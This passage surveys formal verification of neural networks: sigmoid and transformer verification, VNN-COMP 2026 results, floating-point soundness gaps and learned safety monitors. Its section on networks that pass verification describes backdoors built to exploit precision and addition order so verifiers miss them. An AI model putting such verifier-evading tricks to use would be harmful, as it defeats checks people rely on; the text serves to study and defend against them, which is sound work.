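Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for such networks. They connect this gap to a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. An algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, but it has been an open question since the 1950s whether any algorithm can do so when the statements may also contain the exponential function.

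A positive answer to Tarski's question would give a complete verifier for sigmoid networks, since y = σ(t) is the same condition as

y·(e^t + 1) = e^t.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues had already used this kind of translation in *Verisig* (2018). They point out that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven claim about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true.

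Isac and colleagues also prove the converse, that a complete verifier would answer Tarski's question. Their proof has to build multiplication out of activation functions, and it does so through logarithms, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab). For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

The last term, NLReLU, is a rarely used activation function. The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, the proof works in only one direction, so verifying them could be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. Isac and colleagues leave removing NLReLU to future work.

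For networks with a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without relying on any conjecture, but only under conditions on the numbers in the network. They substitute z = e^−x, which turns a neuron such as σ(2x + b) into 1/(1 + e^−b·z²). The query then contains only fractions of polynomials, which Tarski's algorithm can handle. With a second hidden layer, these fractions would appear in exponents, so the substitution no longer helps.

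The proof requires e^b to be rational for every bias b and places a similar condition on the input limits. Stored biases are rational, and no rational number except 0 has a rational exponential, so an ordinary network does not meet the condition. Ivanov and colleagues call the condition mild because arbitrarily small changes to a network can satisfy it, but the theorem then covers only the altered copy.

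The open question matters less in practice, because a branch-and-bound search that keeps dividing a closed, bounded input set can run forever only when the lowest score is exactly θ. If the lowest score is above θ, the search will eventually prove it, and if it is below θ, the search will eventually test a point that is a miss. Allowing a small error ε in the score removes the remaining case, though a reported input may then score slightly above θ, as with Charon. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that the problem with this error allowed is NP-complete, as it is for ReLUs.

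### Verisig and differential equations

The Verisig tool analyses sigmoid networks with software built for moving physical systems. It relies on the fact that the slope of the sigmoid depends only on the sigmoid's own value:

σ′(t) = σ(t)·(1 − σ(t)).

For a neuron with input t, Ivanov and colleagues define g(s) = σ(s·t), where s plays the role of time. At s = 0 the value is ½ for every neuron, and at s = 1 it is σ(t), the output they want. In between, g follows the differential equation

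dg/ds = t·g·(1 − g).

For t = 2, g starts at 0.5 and initially rises at a rate of 0.5. It reaches 0.731 at s = 0.5 and 0.881 at s = 1.

The network becomes a hybrid system, which follows differential equations within a mode and can jump between modes. Each layer is one mode. All its neurons run for one unit of time, and the system then computes the weighted sums for the next layer, resets the clock and sets every neuron back to ½. A separate program, Flow\*, tracks all inputs in a set at once by enclosing their paths in polynomials with error margins. The method is sound because the final enclosure contains every output the network can produce from those inputs, but incomplete because it can also contain outputs the network never produces.

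The translation is most useful when the network controls a vehicle, because the vehicle's motion is usually a hybrid system too, and Flow\* can analyse both together. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must first back up one hill to gain the speed to climb another. They proved that their network, which had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons, would earn a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. They split this range into 12 pieces, each of which took between 8 and 24 minutes to verify. The proof failed for positions from −0.60 to −0.59, and a simulation starting at −0.60 then earned a reward of only 88.

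A mixed-integer encoding that replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight segments was faster than Verisig for small networks and for those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew in proportion to the number of layers. The test covered networks with up to ten layers, with a narrow range of starting positions and the velocity fixed at zero.

According to the 2018 paper, the technique also applies to convolutional, residual and recurrent networks. But in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues still describe the Verisig tool as limited to fully connected networks with smooth activations, and they therefore chose that architecture for their models of camera noise.

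### Enclosing a curve between two lines

Linear bound propagation needs only a straight line above each activation function and another below it, so it works for curves as well. For a sigmoid whose input t lies between −2 and 2, the following lines are valid:

0.465 + 0.197t ≤ σ(t) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197t.

The upper line is close to the tangent at t = 1, and the lower line is close to the tangent at t = −1. A tangent may not be a valid bound, because the sigmoid curves upward below zero and downward above it. For example, the tangent at t = 0.9 would be an unsound upper line because its value at t = −2 is 0.115, which is below the sigmoid's value of 0.119.

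A variant of the example network shows what the lines achieve. It replaces the sharp flaw with a smooth one:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) − 0.5·σ(10(x1 − 0.8)), with θ = 0.1.

Take the box with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.6, where every input is truly positive. The sigmoid's input then runs from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest first term, 0.2, with the highest sigmoid value, 0.881, and gives a lower limit of about −0.24, which is inconclusive. Substituting the upper line for the sigmoid gives

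f(x) ≥ 0.015·x1 + x2 − 0.3795 ≥ 0.129.

This proves that the box contains no miss. The true minimum is about 0.134, so little precision is lost.

Several pairs of lines are usually valid, and the choice affects what a verifier can prove. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, that draw the lines differently. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, DeepPoly verified 30 of 100 digit images and CROWN verified 53. On a tanh network of the same size, DeepPoly verified 38 and CROWN verified 18.

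### Branch and bound beyond ReLU

Splitting a ReLU removes all the error in its bounds. Splitting a sigmoid reduces the error, and more splits reduce it further, but some always remains. In the range from −2 to 2, the two lines above are 0.07 apart. After a split at 0, the lower line for the upper half can be 0.5 + 0.19t while the upper line stays the same, which reduces the average gap to about 0.04.

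GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions and is part of α,β-CROWN. Unlike a ReLU, a curved function has no obvious place to split, so GenBaB picks the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance for many input ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table takes between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per network.

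GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating the gain from each option. It stores linear formulas that relate each neuron directly to the inputs, and uses them to skip the layers in between.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and a limit of 300 seconds. They kept only difficult cases, in which an attack could not change the label and CROWN could not prove that it stays the same. The table shows how many of 100 cases each method proved. GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

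| Activation | 4 layers of 100, bounds only | 4 layers of 100, GenBaB | 4 layers of 500, bounds only | 4 layers of 500, GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| Tanh | 25 | 49 | not tested | not tested |
| Sine | 4 | 60 | 4 | 22 |
| GeLU | 44 | 82 | 27 | 39 |

Most of the improvement on the smaller sine network comes from the choice of which neuron to split. Choosing neurons with a rule adapted from ReLU networks and splitting them in the middle proved 9 cases. The new rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and optimising the split points added 4 more. The wider networks remain difficult, and nobody knows whether their unproved cases contain counterexamples.

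GenBaB can also handle nonlinear properties. In a benchmark on electric power plants, a network outputs an operating plan, and the property requires the plan to obey physical laws involving sines and products. Shi and colleagues treat these laws as extra computation after the network's output. An attack found a violation in one of 23 queries, and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting.

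The same approach could describe a truly positive set with a curved boundary, such as the parabolas in the aircraft study, which Julian and colleagues had to replace with line segments. If p(x) ≥ 0 exactly for the inputs in P, a verifier can try to prove that

max(f(x) − θ, −p(x)) > 0

throughout a box containing P. Every input in the box is then either outside P or above the threshold, so the network has no misses.

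### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Convolutional networks, the standard choice for images, apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. Each step is still a weighted sum, so with ReLUs these networks are piecewise linear and every exact method applies, but their size makes them hard to verify. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* presents a branching strategy for convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed. Smooth activations are manageable when the network is small. GenBaB verified 92 of 100 digit images for a small convolutional sigmoid network, and attacks had shown that no sound method could verify more than 97.

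A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and feeds values from each step into the next. For a sequence of fixed length, a verifier can write out the steps as an ordinary deep network, whose size grows with the sequence. But Isac and colleagues cite results that recurrent sigmoid networks are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation. A verifier for sequences of every length would therefore have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs, which no algorithm can do in general.

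Many recurrent networks are LSTMs, which multiply computed values to control what information they keep. A product depends on two numbers, so the verifier encloses it between planes instead of lines. For example, if u and v are between 0 and 1, u·v is at least as large as both 0 and u + v − 1, and no larger than either u or v. At u = v = 0.5, these bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5, although the product is 0.25.

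Such errors add up over the steps. Shi and colleagues verified 84 of 100 cases, out of a possible 98, for an LSTM that reads a digit in seven strips. PROVER, a verifier designed for recurrent networks, verified 63. For photographs cut into four patches, GenBaB verified only 20 of 100 difficult cases with 32 hidden neurons and 14 with 64.

### Quantised and binarised networks

A quantised network stores its numbers with few digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding can move the false-negative region, so a proof about the original network doesn't carry over to the rounded one. In the example network, rounding every constant to the nearest eighth, including the threshold, changes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.875, 0.75 and 0.125, and the triangle of misses shrinks from 0.09 to 0.0625. If 0.7 had been rounded down to 0.625 instead, the triangle would have grown to about 0.14.

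*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that there is probably no fast general method for verifying quantised networks, even though they have a finite number of possible inputs and a program could in principle test them all. The problem is NP-hard, by the same argument as for ReLU networks, and PSPACE-hard if the property can be any formula about the individual bits of the numbers. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in NP. A false-negative query only compares a score with a threshold, so the PSPACE-hardness result doesn't necessarily apply to it.

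*QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming to verify quantised networks exactly. Exact verifiers also exist for binarised networks, whose weights and internal values can each take only two values, such as −1 and 1. A neuron's output then depends on whether enough of its inputs agree with its weights, so a verifier can write the network as a logical formula and pass it to a solver for such formulas.

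### Graph networks

Graph neural networks take a set of nodes and links as input, such as a molecule or a social network, and update each node from the values of its neighbours. Isac and colleagues report that verification is undecidable for some models of this kind, so no algorithm can answer every query about them. A query about one fixed graph can still be answered if each node adds up its neighbours' values and applies a ReLU, because the updates can then be written as layers of an ordinary ReLU network, which the exact methods can handle. But a proof for one graph does not cover graphs with other links, and a classifier used on new molecules will keep receiving such graphs.

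### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split their input into pieces called tokens and compare every token with every other. This step, called attention, multiplies computed values together, takes exponentials and divides by their sum. No complete method is known for the general case, so verifiers rely on bounds.

Shi and colleagues tested four small vision transformers, each with one or two layers. After they removed the cases that were too easy or that an attack had broken, between 67 and 92 cases remained per network. Bounds alone proved between 1 and 11 of these, and GenBaB proved between 49 and 72. These transformers also contain ReLUs, and splitting only the ReLUs proved between 47 and 70. Splitting the other functions as well therefore proved only one or two more cases per network.

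*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) verified larger transformers that classify text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Chen and colleagues first trained the embeddings so that related words lie close together. For each sentence, they looked for the largest box around the embeddings in which the label provably stays the same. If the box contains all the related words, substituting any combination of them cannot change the label. They computed the bounds with zonotopes, shapes that, like linear bounds, track how different values depend on the same inputs.

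In one task, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and its prediction should not depend on words for gender. Chen and colleagues certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with eight transformer blocks but only 12% for one with ten, although both had a test accuracy of 88%. Their method does not show whether the larger model is less fair or only harder to verify. The paper describes the sentences as training data in one passage and as held out in another. For a three-block model that detects toxic comments, Chen and colleagues certified 50%. Kezins and colleagues avoid having to bound attention by checking only the last layer.

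### Classifiers built to be checked

Developers can choose a network that is easy to check instead of improving the verifier. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) observe that many attackers want only one kind of error. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to accept spam and gains nothing when it blocks a genuine email. The paper's classifiers therefore protect only the positive label.

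The score has the form f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is a simple transformation of the input and g is a convex function, one that curves upwards like a bowl. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. The tangent at one input therefore gives a lower limit on the score at every other input, without any bound propagation. If the network labels x positive, the label stays positive for every change δ with

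‖δ‖ < r(x) = (f(x) − θ) / (L·‖∇g(φ(x))‖\*).

The numerator is the margin above the threshold. L limits how much φ can stretch a change in the input. The last factor measures how steep g is at φ(x), and the star marks the dual of the norm used for δ. For example, if δ is measured by its largest absolute entry, the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of g's partial derivatives at φ(x).

Without its flaw, the example network has the score ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9), which is convex. At (0.9, 0.6) the score is 0.6 and both slopes are 1. With φ(x) = x, L is 1, and the formula gives r = (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.25. Lowering both inputs by 0.25 gives (0.65, 0.35), which lies on the true diagonal and scores 0.1, so no larger radius would be correct here.

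Pfrommer and colleagues make g convex by using ReLUs and allowing negative weights only in the first layer and on direct connections from the input. The full example network does not meet this condition because it subtracts its second ReLU.

Convexity also makes an ordinary false-negative query easy when φ(x) = x and linear constraints describe P. Minimising the score pushes each ReLU's output y down to the larger of 0 and its input t, so the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ t are enough. A single linear program then finds the lowest score in P without splitting. This is consistent with the hardness proof, which needs negative weights. Finding false alarms in such a network means maximising a convex function, which can still be hard.

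Pfrommer and colleagues tested the radius formula on four tasks: distinguishing the digits 3 and 8, shirts and T-shirts, and cats and dogs, and recognising one family of malware. The formula requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which took 0.002 to 0.003 seconds per input. α,β-CROWN took 6 to 9 seconds to check one radius, even on a smaller network. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives only a statistical guarantee, took about 2 seconds per digit and almost two minutes per malware file.

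The certified radii were similar to or larger than those of all other methods when the size of a change was measured by the sum of its absolute entries. On the malware task, they were about 100 times larger than those from smoothing. For other measures of size, the radii were comparable but not the largest.

In the malware task, each pixel stands for one byte, so a radius of r means that an attacker can change up to r bytes without escaping detection. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this guarantee is unlikely to have an immediate practical impact, because reordering unrelated instructions can change far more bytes. The certificate also does not cover malware that the classifier labels harmless before any bytes are changed.

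The restriction on the weights can reduce accuracy. If φ(x) = x, the inputs labelled negative form a convex set. Such a network could in theory still classify the cat and dog training images perfectly, because no cat image in the set is a blend of dog images and no dog image is a blend of cat images, but training with this φ reached only 73.4% accuracy on them. With φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average colour, the negatives no longer have to form a convex set.

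| Network type | Exact method | Bounding method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and other piecewise-linear | case splitting or mixed-integer programming; NP-complete | linear bounds, with splitting | number of undecided neurons |
| Convolutional with ReLU | same as for ReLU | linear bounds, with splitting | size |
| Sigmoid and tanh | one hidden layer under conditions; open for deeper networks | lines around the curve; Verisig | splitting never removes the whole error |
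| Recurrent | for ReLU and fixed length, same as for ReLU | planes around products | length of the sequence |
| Quantised and binarised | integer programming or logic solvers; NP-hard for quantised networks | bounds that allow for rounding | rounding |
| Graph | for ReLU and a fixed graph, same as for ReLU; undecidable for some models | linear bounds for a fixed graph | variety of possible graphs |
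| Transformer | none known in general | linear bounds with splitting; zonotopes | products and exponentials in attention |
| Feature-convex | linear program if φ(x) = x and P is convex with flat sides | closed-form radius | restricted weights can cost accuracy |

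## How large can the network be, and can a result of "no false negatives" be trusted?

The most recent evidence on scale comes from the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, in which 13 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, was credited with settling 3,164 of them, or 94% of the queries. Vibecheck, a new tool built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%.

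| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per query | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | about 10 min on average | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% |
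| VGGNet-16, large photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 100% |

Verifiers have improved a lot on the older problems. Reluplex took between seconds and days on the original ACAS Xu queries, and never finished some of them. Three tools now solve all 186 within the time limit of about two minutes per query.

The 94% does not predict how a verifier will do on a new network. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and they can tune their tools to those benchmarks. The easy safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 of the queries, and without it the winner's share drops to 91%. For another benchmark, built from image classifiers trained to be provably robust, the designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out overall, and 14% did for one of the six networks.

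### Why the number of inputs matters more than the number of neurons

The lattice networks in the table have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools settled every query about them. Their special structure may also help. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller, but they have 3,072 inputs and contain functions that are hard to bound. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the queries about the transformers open.

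VGGNet-16 has even more inputs, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it. Each query covers only a tiny set of images around one photograph, and in some only a single pixel changes, so probably few ReLUs are left undecided.

Covering a whole region requires many such sets. The transformer queries allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range in either direction, so each box spans 2/255 of that range. Covering all possible inputs with boxes this wide takes about 16,000 boxes for two inputs, 34 billion for five and 10^6468 for 3,072. Larger boxes reduce these numbers, but no practical box size makes the number for 3,072 inputs manageable. Extra neurons can make each query slower, exponentially so in the worst case, but they do not add dimensions to cover. A developer can therefore hope to map the entire false-negative region of a controller with four or five inputs, whereas proofs about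 an image classifier usually cover only the regions around chosen images.

### What a timeout means

A query that times out may well have a counterexample. One competition benchmark has 45 queries about binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. Using only PyRAT would have left 44 queries open, at least 35 of which had a counterexample. No tool proved any of the 45 properties.

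When mapping a false-negative region, a developer should therefore treat every unsettled box as a possible miss and include it in the over-approximation.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers try to prove statements about the exact score, as if the network computed with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits (24 in single precision and 53 in double precision). The computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations.

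Suppose a score is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the label is positive if the score is at least 1. In exact arithmetic the score is 1, so the label is positive. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 gives 1, but 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999, which makes the label negative.

The example network has the same problem. At (0.5, 0.5) its exact score is 0.1, which equals the threshold. In double precision, 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 gives 0.09999999999999998, so the network misses this input. In single precision the result is about 0.10000002, so the network labels the input positive. The proof that the network has no misses with x1 ≤ 0.7 is correct for real numbers, but in double precision it fails at this point.

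Rounding also affects the competition's scoring. The organisers run every reported counterexample through a fixed program. If the program's output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that answered UNSAT. In a benchmark of 50 queries about cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one query earned points for both answers, probably because of this rule.

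### Networks that pass verification and fail in use

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in image classifiers without altering their weights. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change alters its label.
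2. They used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to getting another label.
3. They nudged the pixels of that image at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, and kept the nudges that brought the label closer to changing.

They tried this on 64 images with each of five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image inside the supposedly safe set that received a different label. A fast method called Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

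The images in this experiment were deliberately placed at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary images. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images safe but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left a margin that happened to protect against rounding errors. Jia and Rinard also made CROWN give a wrong result, but only with a network they designed for the purpose.

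An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network with a hidden backdoor that exploits numerical errors inside the verifier's own solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead exploited the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. One of their added neurons computes

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

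The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits. The rest of the network uses this neuron to switch between correct and wrong labels. In one version, accuracy on handwritten digits was 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Other backdoors react to the order in which numbers are added. With the same graphics processor and software, one of them gave 0.11% accuracy when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

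Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, in ten configurations. All of them missed the backdoor that reacts to precision. They all caught the easiest of the three backdoors that react to order and missed the hardest, although none of the environments tested triggered the hardest one. A developer who trained the network is unlikely to have introduced such backdoors by accident, so these results matter mostly for networks from an untrusted source.

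A verifier can close this gap if the deployed program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the program. Jia and Rinard suggest instead quantising the network coarsely enough that rounding to the permitted values removes any numerical error. Both solutions restrict how the developer may run the network.

### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming error. Jia and Rinard point out that both Reluplex and MIPVerify have occasionally given incorrect results on large benchmarks. When the right answer is unknown, the competition can detect a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a counterexample. This check is weak. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, searches for counterexamples by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its UNSAT answers as unsound. It still received credit for 204 of them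 and only two penalties.

A verifier's claim to have proved a property can be unsound even when no tool finds a counterexample, as happened on the vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every query in this benchmark as proved, and no participant could produce a counterexample. The result turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026 the tool ACT received credit for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, and again no tool found a counterexample. ACT proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on small photographs (35 against 127) and gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. The ACAS Xu results are more convincing because five tools each proved 139 properties.

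Zhou and colleagues plant the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench by choosing a random point near a training example and training the network to mislabel it. At the same time, they train it to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They then discard any planted point that a stronger attack can find. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

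The 2026 competition included 60 queries of this kind. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and gave one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results. The organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples, so an incorrect result is not always a false proof. The tool Agate, for example, got 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

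Like any test, planted counterexamples can reveal a bug but cannot show that none remain.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can output a proof certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier itself. If the verifier splits cases and solves linear programs, the certificate lists the cases and, for each one, the multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction.

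In the example network, all misses have x2 below 0.6. A certificate for the truly positive inputs with x2 ≥ 0.6 needs two cases, and the first ReLU is on in both.

- If the second ReLU is off, a miss requires x1 + x2 − 0.9 < 0.1. Adding this to x1 + x2 ≥ 1, each with multiplier 1, gives 1 < 1.
- If the second ReLU is on, a miss requires x2 − x1 + 0.5 < 0.1. Adding this to x2 ≥ 0.6 and x1 ≤ 1, again with multiplier 1, gives 0.1 < 0.1.

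The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is a contradiction, without using any information about how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers. Because it only multiplies, adds and compares, it can use exact fractions and avoid rounding. If a bug in the verifier leads to a false UNSAT, the certificate will fail the check, unless the checker has a bug too.

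Zhou and colleagues note that proof production is tied to specific verifiers, so it cannot test most others. The competition does not yet require certificates for UNSAT answers, but Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal. A certificate also proves only the statement in the query. It does not correct a query that describes the truly positive set badly, and if the statement is about real numbers, rounding errors can still make the deployed network miss a positive input.

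### Proving a margin above the threshold

A practical defence against rounding is to prove f(x) ≥ θ + δ instead of f(x) ≥ θ, for some small positive δ. Let E be the largest difference between the exact score and the score that the deployed program computes, over all inputs in the query. Let V be the most by which the verifier's own rounding can raise its lower limit above the true one. If

δ ≥ E + V,

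the deployed score is at least θ for every input in the set, and none of them is a miss.

E has to cover every precision, order of addition and type of hardware the network may run with, and any rounding of the weights and the threshold. If a sensor or file format changes the input before it reaches the network, the developer also has to enlarge the input set.

The example network cannot pass with any positive δ, because truly positive inputs on the diagonal score exactly 0.1. Its owner can instead keep the proof that f(x) ≥ 0.1 for x1 ≤ 0.7 and run the network with a threshold of 0.0999. The input (0.5, 0.5) is then labeled positive in both precisions. The lower threshold also causes false alarms in a thin strip just below the diagonal, which covers about 0.007% of the square.

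Guessing a value for δ is risky. Jia and Rinard warn that a larger margin guarantees nothing unless someone has proved a limit on the errors of both the verifier and the deployed program. They also point out that an attacker can scale the scores. If the last layer multiplies them by 10 million, it multiplies the rounding errors too, and a δ of 0.0001 is then too small to cover those errors.

Standard rounding analysis can supply a limit. When a computer adds n numbers, the error in any order is at most about

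(n − 1) · u · (sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, in single precision. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, this gives about 0.0006. Later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones, so the limit for a deep network may be too large to leave room for a proof. Methods such as Winograd convolution perform different operations and need their own analysis.

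For the neuron that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216, the formula gives a limit of about 4, which is larger than any value the neuron should produce. The developer would therefore have had warning of this backdoor if they had calculated E, but not if they had measured it by running the network in double precision.

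## How has the method been used on networks that predict unsafe states?

A predictive monitor runs alongside a controller and repeatedly checks whether the system could reach an unsafe state within a set time. If so, a simpler controller that has been proven safe takes over, or a planner picks another route. Reachability analysis does this check exactly by computing every state the system could enter. This often takes too long to repeat during operation, so researchers train a neural network to predict the result. A false negative of this network is a state from which the system can reach an unsafe state but for which the network gives no warning.

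Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at v metres per second, and wind can increase its speed by up to 1 metre per second. Within two seconds the drone travels at most 2v + 2 metres, so a state at distance d from the wall is truly positive if d ≤ 2v + 2. At 5 metres per second, every distance up to 12 metres is positive, even though the drone covers only 10 metres in calm air.

Most systems have no such simple formula. Many are hybrid systems, which can jump between modes and for which reachability is undecidable in general. Even approximate answers take time to compute. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, report that a model checker took about 1.5 minutes to label 100 states of a cruise controller, or nearly a second per state. A small network classifies a state in about a millisecond.

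### Neural State Classification

Phan and colleagues trained such networks for six hybrid systems: the electrical potential of a nerve cell, an inverted pendulum on a cart, a quadcopter, a cruise controller, a car's powertrain and a helicopter. The systems have between 2 and 29 variables. The main networks have three hidden layers of 10 neurons each.

The training labels come from two oracles, a simulator for deterministic systems and the model checker dReal for the others. When dReal returns UNSAT, the answer is sound, but its other answer is only correct up to a small numerical error. The oracle therefore makes up to two attempts at a proof:

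1. It tries to refute the claim that the system can reach danger from this state. If it succeeds, the state is negative.
2. Otherwise, it tries to refute the claim that the system cannot reach danger. If it succeeds, the state is positive.

If both attempts failed, Phan and colleagues planned to label the state positive, which would have made the labelled set a slight over-approximation of P. In their experiments, the two attempts never both failed.

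Positive states can be rare, and a network trained on few of them classifies them poorly. Phan and colleagues produce more by starting from an unsafe state and simulating the system backwards in time, since every state on such a path can reach the unsafe state.

The table shows results for the networks with sigmoid-type activations, tested on 10,000 states drawn evenly from the state space.

| System | Training states | Accuracy | Misses as a share of all test states |
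|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | 20,000 | 99.81% | 0.10% |
| Pendulum | 20,000 | 99.98% | 0% |
| Quadcopter | 20,000 | 99.83% | 0.10% |
| Cruise controller | 20,000 | 99.95% | 0.01% |
| Helicopter | 20,000 | 98.49% | 0.84% |
| Helicopter | 1 million | 99.92% | 0.04% |
| Powertrain | 20,000 | 96.68% | 1.28% |
| Powertrain | 1 million | 99.25% | 0.33% |

With the best classifier for each system, accuracy ranged from 99.25% to 99.98% and the false-negative rate was at most 0.33%.

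These rates understate how often the network misses a dangerous (positive) state, because they are percentages of all states, including harmless ones. In a second set of tests, where half of the states were positive, false negatives from the powertrain network trained on 20,000 states made up 0.86% of all states, or about 1.7% of the positive ones. The 0.33% in the table corresponds to at most about 2.3% of the positive states. This limit comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training state. Its false negatives made up 14.51% of evenly drawn powertrain states, so at least about that share must be positive.

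Accuracy also depends on where the test states come from. Phan and colleagues added states that the system visits in simulated runs to the training data, then also tested on states of this kind. Accuracy on the powertrain was then 100%, probably because its usual states are easy to classify. On the cruise controller, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 99.14%.

They supported a claim about the true miss rate with a sequential test, which draws new states until the evidence is strong enough. For the claim that at most 0.2% of states are misses, the test compares a rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.3%. A miss is 3 times as likely under the higher rate, while a state that is not a miss is 0.999/0.997 times as likely under the lower rate. The test stops when the whole sample is about 99 times as likely under one rate as under the other, which keeps the chance of a wrong answer near 1%.

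The test takes about 2,300 states if there are no misses, and each miss adds about 550. The sigmoid networks passed on all four systems, after 2,300 to 2,900 states. A network with a true miss rate of 0.25% could pass more than 1% of the time, because the test's 1% error limit only covers rates of at least 0.3% or at most 0.1%.

### Verifying a drone's safety monitor

A drone's planner can use information about where the monitor fails, as well as how often, to avoid those states or treat them as dangerous. Yel and colleagues combined a learned monitor with verification for this kind of application. Yel (2023) writes in *Safe and Generalizable Autonomy under Uncertainty* that networks imitate the safety decisions of reachability analysis and verification tools ensure safety. According to Bortolussi and colleagues, the verification identifies input regions that might produce false negatives.

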